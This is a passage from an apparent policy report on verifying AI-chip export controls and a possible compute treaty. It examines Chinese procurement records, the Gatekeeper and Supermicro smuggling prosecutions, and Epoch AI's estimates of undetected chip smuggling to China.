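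Some tenders failed. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist some of its requests after the controls tightened. These failures are evidence that the controls had some effect. Relisting also complicates counting, since the same unmet need can appear in the records twice.

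C4ADS's 2026 study covers a much shorter period, from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). Of its four printed examples, only the purchase of four A100s is an awarded contract for named AI chips. The others are for networking and server equipment, a facial-recognition server with no chip model given, and a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that had not yet led to an award. If the total of 56 includes chips from that tender, "procured" is too strong.

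Baptista (2026), reporting for Reuters, found four universities that had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Beihang bought a machine with four A100s and the Harbin Institute of Technology bought one with eight, although both universities are on an American blacklist. Two more universities sought similar machines, but the outcomes were unclear. Baptista could not establish how any of the servers reached China.

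Whether a notice suggests smuggling also depends on the export rules in force on its date. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* identifies at least seven universities with military links that were seeking H200s. Since January 2026, H200s have in principle been able to reach China under an American licence, so a request made after that is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

### The data centres planned in Xinjiang

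All these purchases are small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on much larger plans, drawing on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Asia Business Daily's summary, misleadingly titled *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024, which together were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. All the companies involved said they aimed to acquire H100s and H200s, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

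About 70 per cent of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was meant for a single site in Yiwu County, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Nyocor, an energy company, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, beginning with 250 servers, but the project had no stated source of chips.

Two former senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they thought China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in total. People familiar with American investigations and with the Chinese black market knew of no network that could supply more than 100,000. But the officials' figure was a guess, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has estimated that smugglers brought in around 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. The gap between the plans and the officials' figure could mean that the plans were unrealistic or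 that the officials had missed many chips.

Some of the projects went beyond planning. Bloomberg's reporters confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu, and RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. The operators may have intended to fill some of the space with Chinese chips. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* describes a June 2025 tender in Urumqi that combined more than 8,000 H200s with 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers using Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies also had a motive to exaggerate, since local officials were offering investors a 20 per cent discount on electricity. Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had obtained the 115,000 chips or would be able to.

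In *Hardwired Repression*, a C4ADS report, Kondi (2026) also searched Xinjiang's records, reviewing about 420,000 approved projects and picking out those that mentioned data centres. But the American chips in the documents from 2024 and 2025 were below the export-control threshold, and some were ordinary gaming cards for a surveillance system at a vocational school. Bloomberg's approvals fall within the same two years, so whether a researcher finds 115,000 restricted chips or none can apparently depend on the choice of documents and search terms.

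### From a plan to a working chip

These studies mix documents from different stages of a purchase, and reports about them often use "buy", "seek" and "acquire" interchangeably. The table separates five stages.

| Stage | Typical document | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Investment approval | A company described a project using these chips, and a local government approved it | 115,000 H100s and H200s in Xinjiang and Qinghai |
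| Order | Tender notice | A buyer asked for the chips | Eight H200s for the PLA Air Force Medical University |
| Award | Award notice | A named seller won the contract | Four A100s for the communications academy |
| Delivery | Acceptance certificate, customs entry or serial numbers | The goods reached the buyer | None in WireScreen's records |
| Working chip | Research paper or inspection | Somebody used the chip | Four H200s in a paper on detecting AI-made images |

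John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, told the Times that his data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records do not support "irrefutably", because they show only that sellers agreed to deliver the chips. Some sellers probably did deliver, especially since buyers kept returning to the market for three years after the first ban. Still, a Chinese diplomat could respond to any single notice by saying that the chips never arrived.

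Research papers are harder to dismiss. Reuters found that researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities had reported training a model on four H200s. They had no obvious reason to invent this, but they might have rented the chips, possibly from a data centre abroad. The paper therefore proves that they used the chips, but not where the chips were.

Plans and tenders have the advantage of being available early. Bloomberg described the Xinjiang projects seven to nine months after their approval, when most had apparently not been built. Baptista reported Beihang's purchase eleven days after the notice appeared.

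### The quantities beside a training run

Suppose all 56 chips in C4ADS's sample were H100s, and somebody gathered them in one place and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed. They would perform

56 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP a day,

and would need about 14 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The chips were in fact spread over several cities, and some were slower models.

WireScreen's records include one contract large enough to matter. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. If each computer had eight H100s, the cluster could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 76 days. But the price comes to about $116,000 per computer, less than half the $300,000 assumed for an eight-chip server in the Larkmoor example, so most of the computers probably had fewer or slower chips.

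The 115,000 chips in the Xinjiang plans could in theory do the same run in two and a half days. They would have been comparable to the roughly 100,000 H100s that xAI used to train its model Grok 3. However, such large numbers appear only in plans. The documents that come closest to proving possession concern four or eight chips.

An Nvidia spokesman told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the military's requests fell far short of that. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the notices as proof of a large military training run, but it does little to rebut the charge that chips are getting past the ban. Some military uses also need few chips. One cyber unit, for example, asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

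Analysts cannot scale these samples up to a national total because they don't know what share of all purchases leads to a public notice naming the chip. C4ADS's 56 chips would imply a total of 560 if that share were one in ten, and 56,000 if it were one in a thousand. Private companies, which buy most of the world's AI chips, don't have to publish tenders, classified purchases are not public, and some notices give a specification instead of a model name. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites examples including a PLA laboratory's request for 16 H100s, but acknowledges that its documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

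### Hidden buyers and vanished records

Some notices omit the buyer's name. Kondi found China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary serving a customer listed only as "A Unit", a label that generally stands for a military or intelligence body. The Wire China treats such redactions as a sign of a sensitive state organisation. That inference about the type of buyer is reasonable, but it doesn't give the analyst a name or address to investigate.

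Other notices disappear after publication. Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual requests, partly because the documents are no longer online and partly because they are sensitive. McFaul and colleagues cannot draw firm conclusions about growth because they lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, tested 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that 78 per cent still worked in July 2023. Most of the losses came from redesigned or unreachable websites. Officials had apparently removed about 2 per cent of the documents from sites that otherwise worked.

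Limits on company data hinder the matching more, because the analyst needs to know who owns the seller. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that the data company Wind had blocked foreign users from seeing firms' shareholders and ultimate controllers, and that restrictions on its data had widened since September 2022. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha had also become inaccessible from abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023).

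Researchers found ways around this. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) mentions virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in China, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao who offer the blocked data for a fee. WireScreen now sells information on more than 20 million Chinese entities. Outsiders can therefore still buy the information, but they depend on a few vendors and may be unable to check the original entry. The legal risk has also grown. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, warned that China's revised anti-espionage law could make it an offence to obtain even public information.

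### Does publishing the findings close the source?

Chinese authorities restricted material that included procurement documents, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by investingLive. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* relays a Journal report that American research based on open sources, including CSET's own, partly prompted the restrictions.

But the decline began earlier and has other causes. Brussee and von Carnap estimate that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 per cent of its policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. They attribute the wider loss of information to privacy rules and technical faults as well as to rivalry with the United States. The tenders also continued after The Times and C4ADS published their findings in August 2024. Beihang posted its notice for four A100s in March 2026. One decision can close a national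 database, but thousands of purchasing offices write tenders, and many of their staff may never have heard of C4ADS. Nobody can tell how many buyers did notice the findings and hid their purchases.

Keeping references private, as Probasco and colleagues do, may protect a source for longer, but it stops other governments from checking the evidence. An investigator could instead save a dated copy of each notice and deposit it with an independent archive, so that the evidence survives if the page is removed.

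### A treaty duty to keep the records open

An agreement could require each party to publish a notice of every public purchase of AI chips above a certain size, number the notices in sequence and keep them online for some years. The numbering would matter most, because other parties could tell from a gap that a notice was missing, even without knowing its contents. Brussee and von Carnap used gaps in the serial numbers of State Council documents to calculate the council's publication rate. The agreement could also require parties to publish acceptance certificates with the chips' serial numbers, which would provide evidence of delivery.

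Such a rule would be easy to evade through private buyers, rented chips and purchases split into small lots. The parties would probably also insist on an exemption for military secrets, the United States as much as China. The rule would be most useful for large civilian data centres, where most of the compute is.

It would produce false alarms there too. By June 2025, at most a handful of the 39 approved projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai were known to have started construction or won computing contracts. If a treaty had been in force, China might have had to convince the other parties that some thirty data centres existed only on paper.

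## Operation Gatekeeper and the Supermicro case: what exposed two smuggling schemes

Customs data and purchasing notices show little about how restricted chips get from a legal seller to a Chinese buyer. Two American prosecutions show part of that route. Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025, was an investigation of a ring that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States and disguised them for export. In the Supermicro case, which became public in March 2026, prosecutors allege that insiders at the American server maker arranged $2.5 billion in sales to a front company in Southeast Asia. Outsiders could not have obtained most of the evidence in either case.

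### How the Gatekeeper ring worked

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. The Department of Justice said in its December 8 announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. CyberScoop, citing court documents, reported more than 7,000 chips. Both totals include chips that agents stopped, so fewer reached China.

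In October 2024, according to The Wire China, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November, a courier collected the boards and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. For a second order of 300 baseboards, Hsu named a Thai company as the user. Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security intercepted those goods in Atlanta in February 2025.

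The ring then turned to warehouses around New York. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement against the New York businessman Fanyue Gong, describes workers covering Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan. A shipping company declared that similar goods were "adapters" that needed no licence and were bound for an air-freight site near Toronto.

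On May 10, 2025, agents learned of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics company that leased the building told them 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling, and the next day the bureau took the goods away.

The owners of the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the statement against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company, the owners offered $1 million for the goods and first sent six people to inspect them, at least four of whom were Yuan's employees. The agents watched the inspection, accepted the money and detained the goods, worth about $30.3 million, when the trucks came the next morning.

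Hsu's plea settles his own part. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so the accounts of what they did remain allegations.

| Question | Operation Gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| What first raised suspicion? | Not public. The earliest known official action is the Atlanta interception of February 2025 |
| What evidence proved the case? | Against Hsu, his guilty plea, supported by bank transfers and shipping records. Against Gong and Yuan, not yet proved: chat messages, insiders, undercover work and the chips themselves |
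| What could an outsider have seen? | Vacant offices, a brand with no online trace, and links between Chinese companies, but only after learning the names |
| How long from first shipment to public exposure? | About 13 months, from November 2024 to December 2025 |

The vacant offices were the most accessible clue. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that the business addresses Hsu gave in Sugar Land, Texas, were empty suites. Anyone could have visited them, but an outsider had no reason to. Hao Global bought its chips in the United States from an American seller, so the purchase left no customs record, and the later export filings are confidential.

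### The Supermicro allegations

The charges name Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered them, often through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

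Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The official announcement gives a value for only one batch that went to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, although press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. At the $300,000 per eight-chip server assumed for Larkmoor, $510 million is 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. Even if they were all H100s, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed.

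Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun admitted only his own guilt, so Liaw can still contest the same events.

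Supermicro is not a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day the charges became public. It later said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

Taiwan is separately investigating a similar scheme. Prosecutors raided Supermicro's offices there in June 2026 and detained an Nvidia employee in July on suspicion of falsifying business documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. They have relied on laws against forged paperwork because selling the chips to China is not strictly a crime in Taiwan. Under an international agreement on chips, prosecutors would face the same difficulty in any member country that had not written the agreement's limits into domestic law.

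| Question | Supermicro case |
|---|---|
| What first raised suspicion? | For the government, not public. Inside Supermicro, compliance staff held shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew |
| What evidence proved the case? | Against Sun, his guilty plea. Against Liaw and Chang, not yet proved: encrypted messages, false documents and warehouse camera footage |
| What could an outsider have seen? | Supermicro's earlier export offence, a 2024 accusation against it and, possibly, Company-1's imports |
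| How long from first shipment to public exposure? | Roughly 15 to 26 months, since sales began at some point in 2024 and the charges became public in March 2026 |

There were real warnings about Supermicro, but they were vague. Fortune (2026) reports that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. In 2024 Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, accused Supermicro of violating export controls, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. But Supermicro's sales reached $12.7 billion in a single quarter, and an investigator can't tell from a company's poor reputation which of its customers to look at.

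Electricity use might have been a better test. At the Larkmoor price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips, which would need around 100 megawatts. The true figure may be much lower, since newer servers cost more. Even so, an outsider who had found Company-1 in purchased import records could have asked where its data centre was. Someone at Supermicro may have asked this too. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

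### Evidence that needed state power

The Gatekeeper agents found a pattern of false descriptions in export filings, along with the name of a Colorado company listed as the exporter. Bank records linked Hao Global to its Chinese funders, who sent it more than $50 million. The agents could also detain pallets, open the boxes and count the chips. A journalist has no legal power to do any of this, and might well have been prosecuted for offering to sell the goods back for $1 million, as the agents did.

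Public information mostly helped the agents interpret what they had already found. They searched for Sandkyan online and concluded that the brand was fictitious. They found public financial records that described the ring's Hong Kong customer as part of a Shenzhen company's network. They also found that the Colorado company's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Anyone could have made these checks at little expense, but the agents began each one with a name taken from a box or a confidential form.

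Outsiders investigated effectively once they had a company's name. After court documents in early 2026 identified the Hong Kong customer as Fortune Global, The Wire China found that someone had set up its website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company. A supplier had also described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary, although on paper a single individual owned Fortune Global. The website disappeared after the magazine contacted Shengda, but the reporters had wisely kept an archived copy.

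The ring's planning gives a rare view of which checks smugglers fear. After the bureau detained the goods, one member circulated a document on how to explain them. Fox reproduces its warning that one of the ring's companies was a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny. The document suggested "building a simple company website" as cover. It also warned that naming a Singapore company as the seller might lead investigators to that company's international bank-transfer records, but proposed no way to disguise them. Faking a payment history is harder than making a shell company look convincing online because it needs the cooperation of banks.

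Trade documents were just as easy to change. In June 2025 agents followed 85 A100s from Yuan's Virginia office to a New Jersey warehouse, where a packing slip listed a buyer in Germany. Three days later the paperwork listed Taiwan as the destination. Anyone who relied on either declaration would probably have been wrong about where the chips were going.

Insiders can give testimony without being legally compelled to. The logistics company's representative gave the agents photographs of opened Nvidia products and copies of delivery orders, and might have given a reporter the same material. But workers may have more reason to cooperate with federal agents, who can investigate them too.

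In a dispute between states, the detained chips would be the best evidence, since experts from a third country could examine them. The servers that allegedly reached China are no longer available to examine. The claim that they arrived there depends on messages, documents and witnesses in an American prosecution, which China could dismiss as one-sided.

### Seller audits and end-use checks

Both schemes first required convincing the seller that the sale was legitimate. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. A visit to the Sugar Land offices would have cost very little compared with a $10.8 million order.

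Supermicro's compliance staff did more, but the defendants allegedly worked around them. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025. When the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December, some of the same replicas were there with altered labels, and Sun allegedly lied to the inspecting officer.

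Officials can carry out an end-use check before they grant a licence or after the goods arrive. The December visit was a post-delivery check, made about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors filed charges three months after the visit. They have not said whether the inspection revealed the scheme or whether they already knew about it.

The replicas also point to a weakness in the random sampling suggested for Megaspeed, which works only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. Because a serial number on a sticker is not enough, inspectors would need to switch on the selected machines, read the identity stored in each chip and compare it with the manufacturer's records. That takes longer than counting boxes, and a buyer can plausibly object that the hardware is not yet connected to power.

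Seller checks can still stop a shipment. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged attempt in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million through a false customer in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the order. The alleged buyers were not arrested until March 2026, so for more than two years the public had no sign that the controls had worked. In July 2026, Nvidia tightened its checks by drawing up a list of approved buyers and sending staff to customers' data centres.

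### How many checks the bureau can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for its task. Gerut reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls from an implied total of around 540. Congress had already raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for 2026. More funding will not immediately replace lost experience, though. The Wire China describes a steady loss of staff since the start of 2025, with two officials who worked on Chinese technology reportedly forced out.

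In the early 2020s the bureau typically reported on the order of a thousand end-use checks a year. These covered all kinds of controlled goods worldwide, so only some involved AI servers. An agreement on compute would need its own inspectors or a large share of another organization's.

Smugglers can also move chips between inspections. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left in about three weeks. An inspector making a yearly visit to Company-1 in April could have found every server in place, and all of them could have been gone by May, eleven months before the next visit.

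### Informants

Agents learned much of what they knew from people inside the Gatekeeper ring's supply chain. One of them, an employee of Yuan's company, agreed to help without payment or leniency after agents approached him, according to Fox. He told them about the chips in the Virginia office, sent photographs and handed over the Nvidia labels that the ring had asked him to remove.

It is less clear whether anyone volunteered the first information. Grunewald told The Wire China that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". But O'Neill writes only that agents who were already investigating "received information" about the pallets, the same day they interviewed the logistics company's representative. The agents may have approached the source first.

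Grunewald wants the bureau to be able to reward informants, perhaps with a share of the penalty, and points to a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 that could strengthen their incentives. American securities regulators pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what they collect in big cases. At those rates, an informant would have received $25 million to $76 million from the $252 million penalty that the bureau announced in February 2026 against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-production equipment, for illegal shipments to China. Large rewards would also attract false reports, which someone would have to investigate.

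Rewards do not protect informants. Fox leaves out the name of Yuan's employee but quotes messages he exchanged in small group chats, so the other members must know who he is. He at least lives in the United States and helped its government against a private company. Under a treaty, an insider who exposed a secret state data centre would be betraying his own government, which might treat the report as espionage. A promise of anonymity or a foreign reward would be much less persuasive to such an insider.

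### The schemes that prosecutors never see

Prosecutions reveal only schemes that eventually failed, but the court files in these two cases contain some evidence about methods that worked, at least for a while. Hsu's first shipment got through, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers months before prosecutors charged them.

The objection applies more strongly to the mix of cases. Suppose 100 smuggling rings exist. Sixty use American warehouses, and investigators catch 30 per cent of those. The other 40 work entirely abroad, and investigators catch 5 per cent of those. Court files would then cover 18 rings with American warehouses and two without, so the share using American warehouses would appear to be 90 per cent instead of 60. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, was struck that the Gatekeeper ring operated inside the United States, where law enforcement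 is most active, and asked how many others there were.

Investigations probably also need state power less than court cases suggest. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually takes bank records, messages or witnesses. A scheme that left only public traces would therefore seldom reach a courtroom. The parties to an agreement could set a lower standard for demanding an explanation. The court papers also don't rule out a public source for the first lead, since O'Neill notes that his statement leaves out much of what he knows.

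Court records also lag several years behind the smuggling. A lawyer who specialises in export enforcement told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. Both schemes were under way by 2024. If later schemes take as long to surface, chips smuggled in 2026 will mostly appear in court records in 2028 or later, and a lack of cases before then will be very weak evidence of how many got through.

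## Estimating the smuggling that nobody saw

Court cases and press investigations up to the end of 2025 cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted to China or went missing. Much smuggling has probably left no such record. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total, including undetected smuggling, was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. The range should probably be even wider.

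### Two routes to the same total

Every successfully smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. The estimate of diverted chips starts from a list of 12 alleged cases and scales up their total to account for undetected smuggling. The list leaves out shipments known to have failed, so Hao Global, the company in Operation Gatekeeper, accounts for only 1,776 chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list.

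The resale route multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. On a ratio scale, the middles of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to around 143,000. A full simulation gives a somewhat higher number, because a few very large sellers raise the total more than small ones lower it.

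The evidence on sellers is limited. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and reached 25. Reporters published fewer counts in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to between 20 and 200 sellers. A seller may also advertise chips that another seller holds, so both appear to have the same stock.

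Epoch AI combined these guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from its assumed range and works out the total. The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. The diversion route gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale route about 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). These ranges reflect how unsure the modellers were about their inputs, rather than the random sampling error reported in an opinion poll.

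### The detection rate decides the answer

Epoch AI estimates total diversion by dividing known diversion by the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. Its median guess for that rate is about 25 per cent. The table shows how much the estimated total depends on that guess. The middle column uses the raw allegations, and the last column uses a rough figure for what remains after Epoch AI's discounts.

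| Detection rate | Total from 300,000 alleged | Total from about 150,000 after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 10% | 3 million | 1.5 million |

The discounts are needed because most of the allegations are unproved and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went there, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The midpoints are equivalent to about 106,000 H100s for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The ten smaller cases add about 30,000. Epoch AI then assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total from 191,000 to roughly 150,000.

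At a 25 per cent detection rate, that gives 600,000, fairly close to the model's 530,000. The difference probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases. The totals at detection rates of 80 and 10 per cent nearly match the ends of the published range for the diversion route. The width of that range therefore depends much more on the assumed detection rate than on the evidence from indictments and customs records.

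Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the percentage. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 24.5 (the square root of 10 × 60), and lognormal distributions are a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples. The discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the total, which is 190,000 if the range stops at 80 per cent and 250,000 if it stops at 60.

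A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's detection rate was influenced by estimates for other crimes, which suggest that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has audited a random sample of chip buyers, as a tax agency can do with taxpayers to learn how much its ordinary checks miss.

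The median implies about 400,000 undetected H100-equivalents. That would take three more schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one, or about 225 the size of Hao Global's confirmed shipments. Three huge schemes would be hard to hide for long. Hundreds of small ones seem more plausible, but the known total comes almost entirely from two large cases, so it is little evidence of how many small ones there are.

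### Do the two routes confirm each other?

The two medians differ by only about a third, so the estimates appear to confirm each other. Five cases appear in both lists, but they account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the alleged diversion. Some overlap is expected, since a smuggled chip should be visible at both ends of its route.

The agreement between the two estimates is still weak evidence, because their ranges are so wide that a true total of 300,000 or 1.5 million would fit both. It also depends on the assumed detection rate. The diversion route would have given about 265,000 with a median rate of 50 per cent and about 1.3 million with 10 per cent, and the case evidence doesn't rule out either rate. Working backwards from the resale range doesn't help much, because even if that range is right, the detection rate could be anything from about 6 to 57 per cent,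 which is roughly what Epoch AI had already assumed.

Epoch AI narrowed the final range by averaging the results of the two routes, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows a range when the errors are independent, because a high estimate from one route often offsets a low estimate from the other. Here, both routes rely on the same few newspaper investigations and on assumptions set by the same analysts, so their errors are probably related. A more cautious method would treat the routes as competing models and, in each round of the simulation, use the result from only one of them. That would give a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

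### How independent are the three public estimates?

Two earlier estimates seem to support Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its simulation covered shell companies re-exporting small lots from resellers and cloud companies buying large lots as fronts. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

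ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Median | 140,000 chips | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| 90% range | About 17,000 to 770,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
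| Borrowed from the others | Nothing | The CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation | CNAS's seller counts for 2024 and volumes per seller |

These three estimates are far from independent. CNAS and Epoch AI both use as evidence a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that The Information reported in August 2024, and ChinaTalk inherits it from CNAS. Epoch AI also received feedback from the analysts behind the other two estimates, which is good practice but makes a shared mistake harder to spot. Only the diversion route is substantially new.

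ChinaTalk's estimate also shows how unstable these models are. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public, although the smuggling itself had not changed. If a treaty body tracked smuggling this way, a successful prosecution could look like a surge in cheating.

ChinaTalk provides a useful check on the high end by estimating that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources, including chips it rents abroad. Dividing the raw allegations by 10 per cent gives 3 million, which would exceed that total. ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by a separate calculation from the needs of Chinese AI models, but its supply-side estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so smuggling could be several times larger or smaller and the two totals would still be consistent.

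Writers who repeat a modelled figure tend to leave out its range. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" of more than 450,000 smuggled chips and gives no range. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group added its smuggling estimate to its chip ownership data on April 30, the day after publication. An analyst who used those ownership figures to check the smuggling estimate would therefore partly be checking it against itself.

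### What has come out since April 2026

The most important new evidence comes from comparing two countries' trade statistics. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. A smuggler has to mislead Malaysian customs, but buying the chips is legal in China, so the importer there may describe them accurately.

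The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's price per unit of compute, or about 85,000 at the Larkmoor price. C4ADS had found only $13.4 million worth in individual shipment records, so national totals can reveal a flow that those records hardly show.

The difference may have innocent causes. Two customs services may classify the same server differently, and an importing country may credit goods to Malaysia that passed through a third country. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips. Even if all of them did, adding them to Epoch AI's total could count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's missing chips or the Supermicro servers could be among them. The finding mainly makes the lowest estimates less likely.

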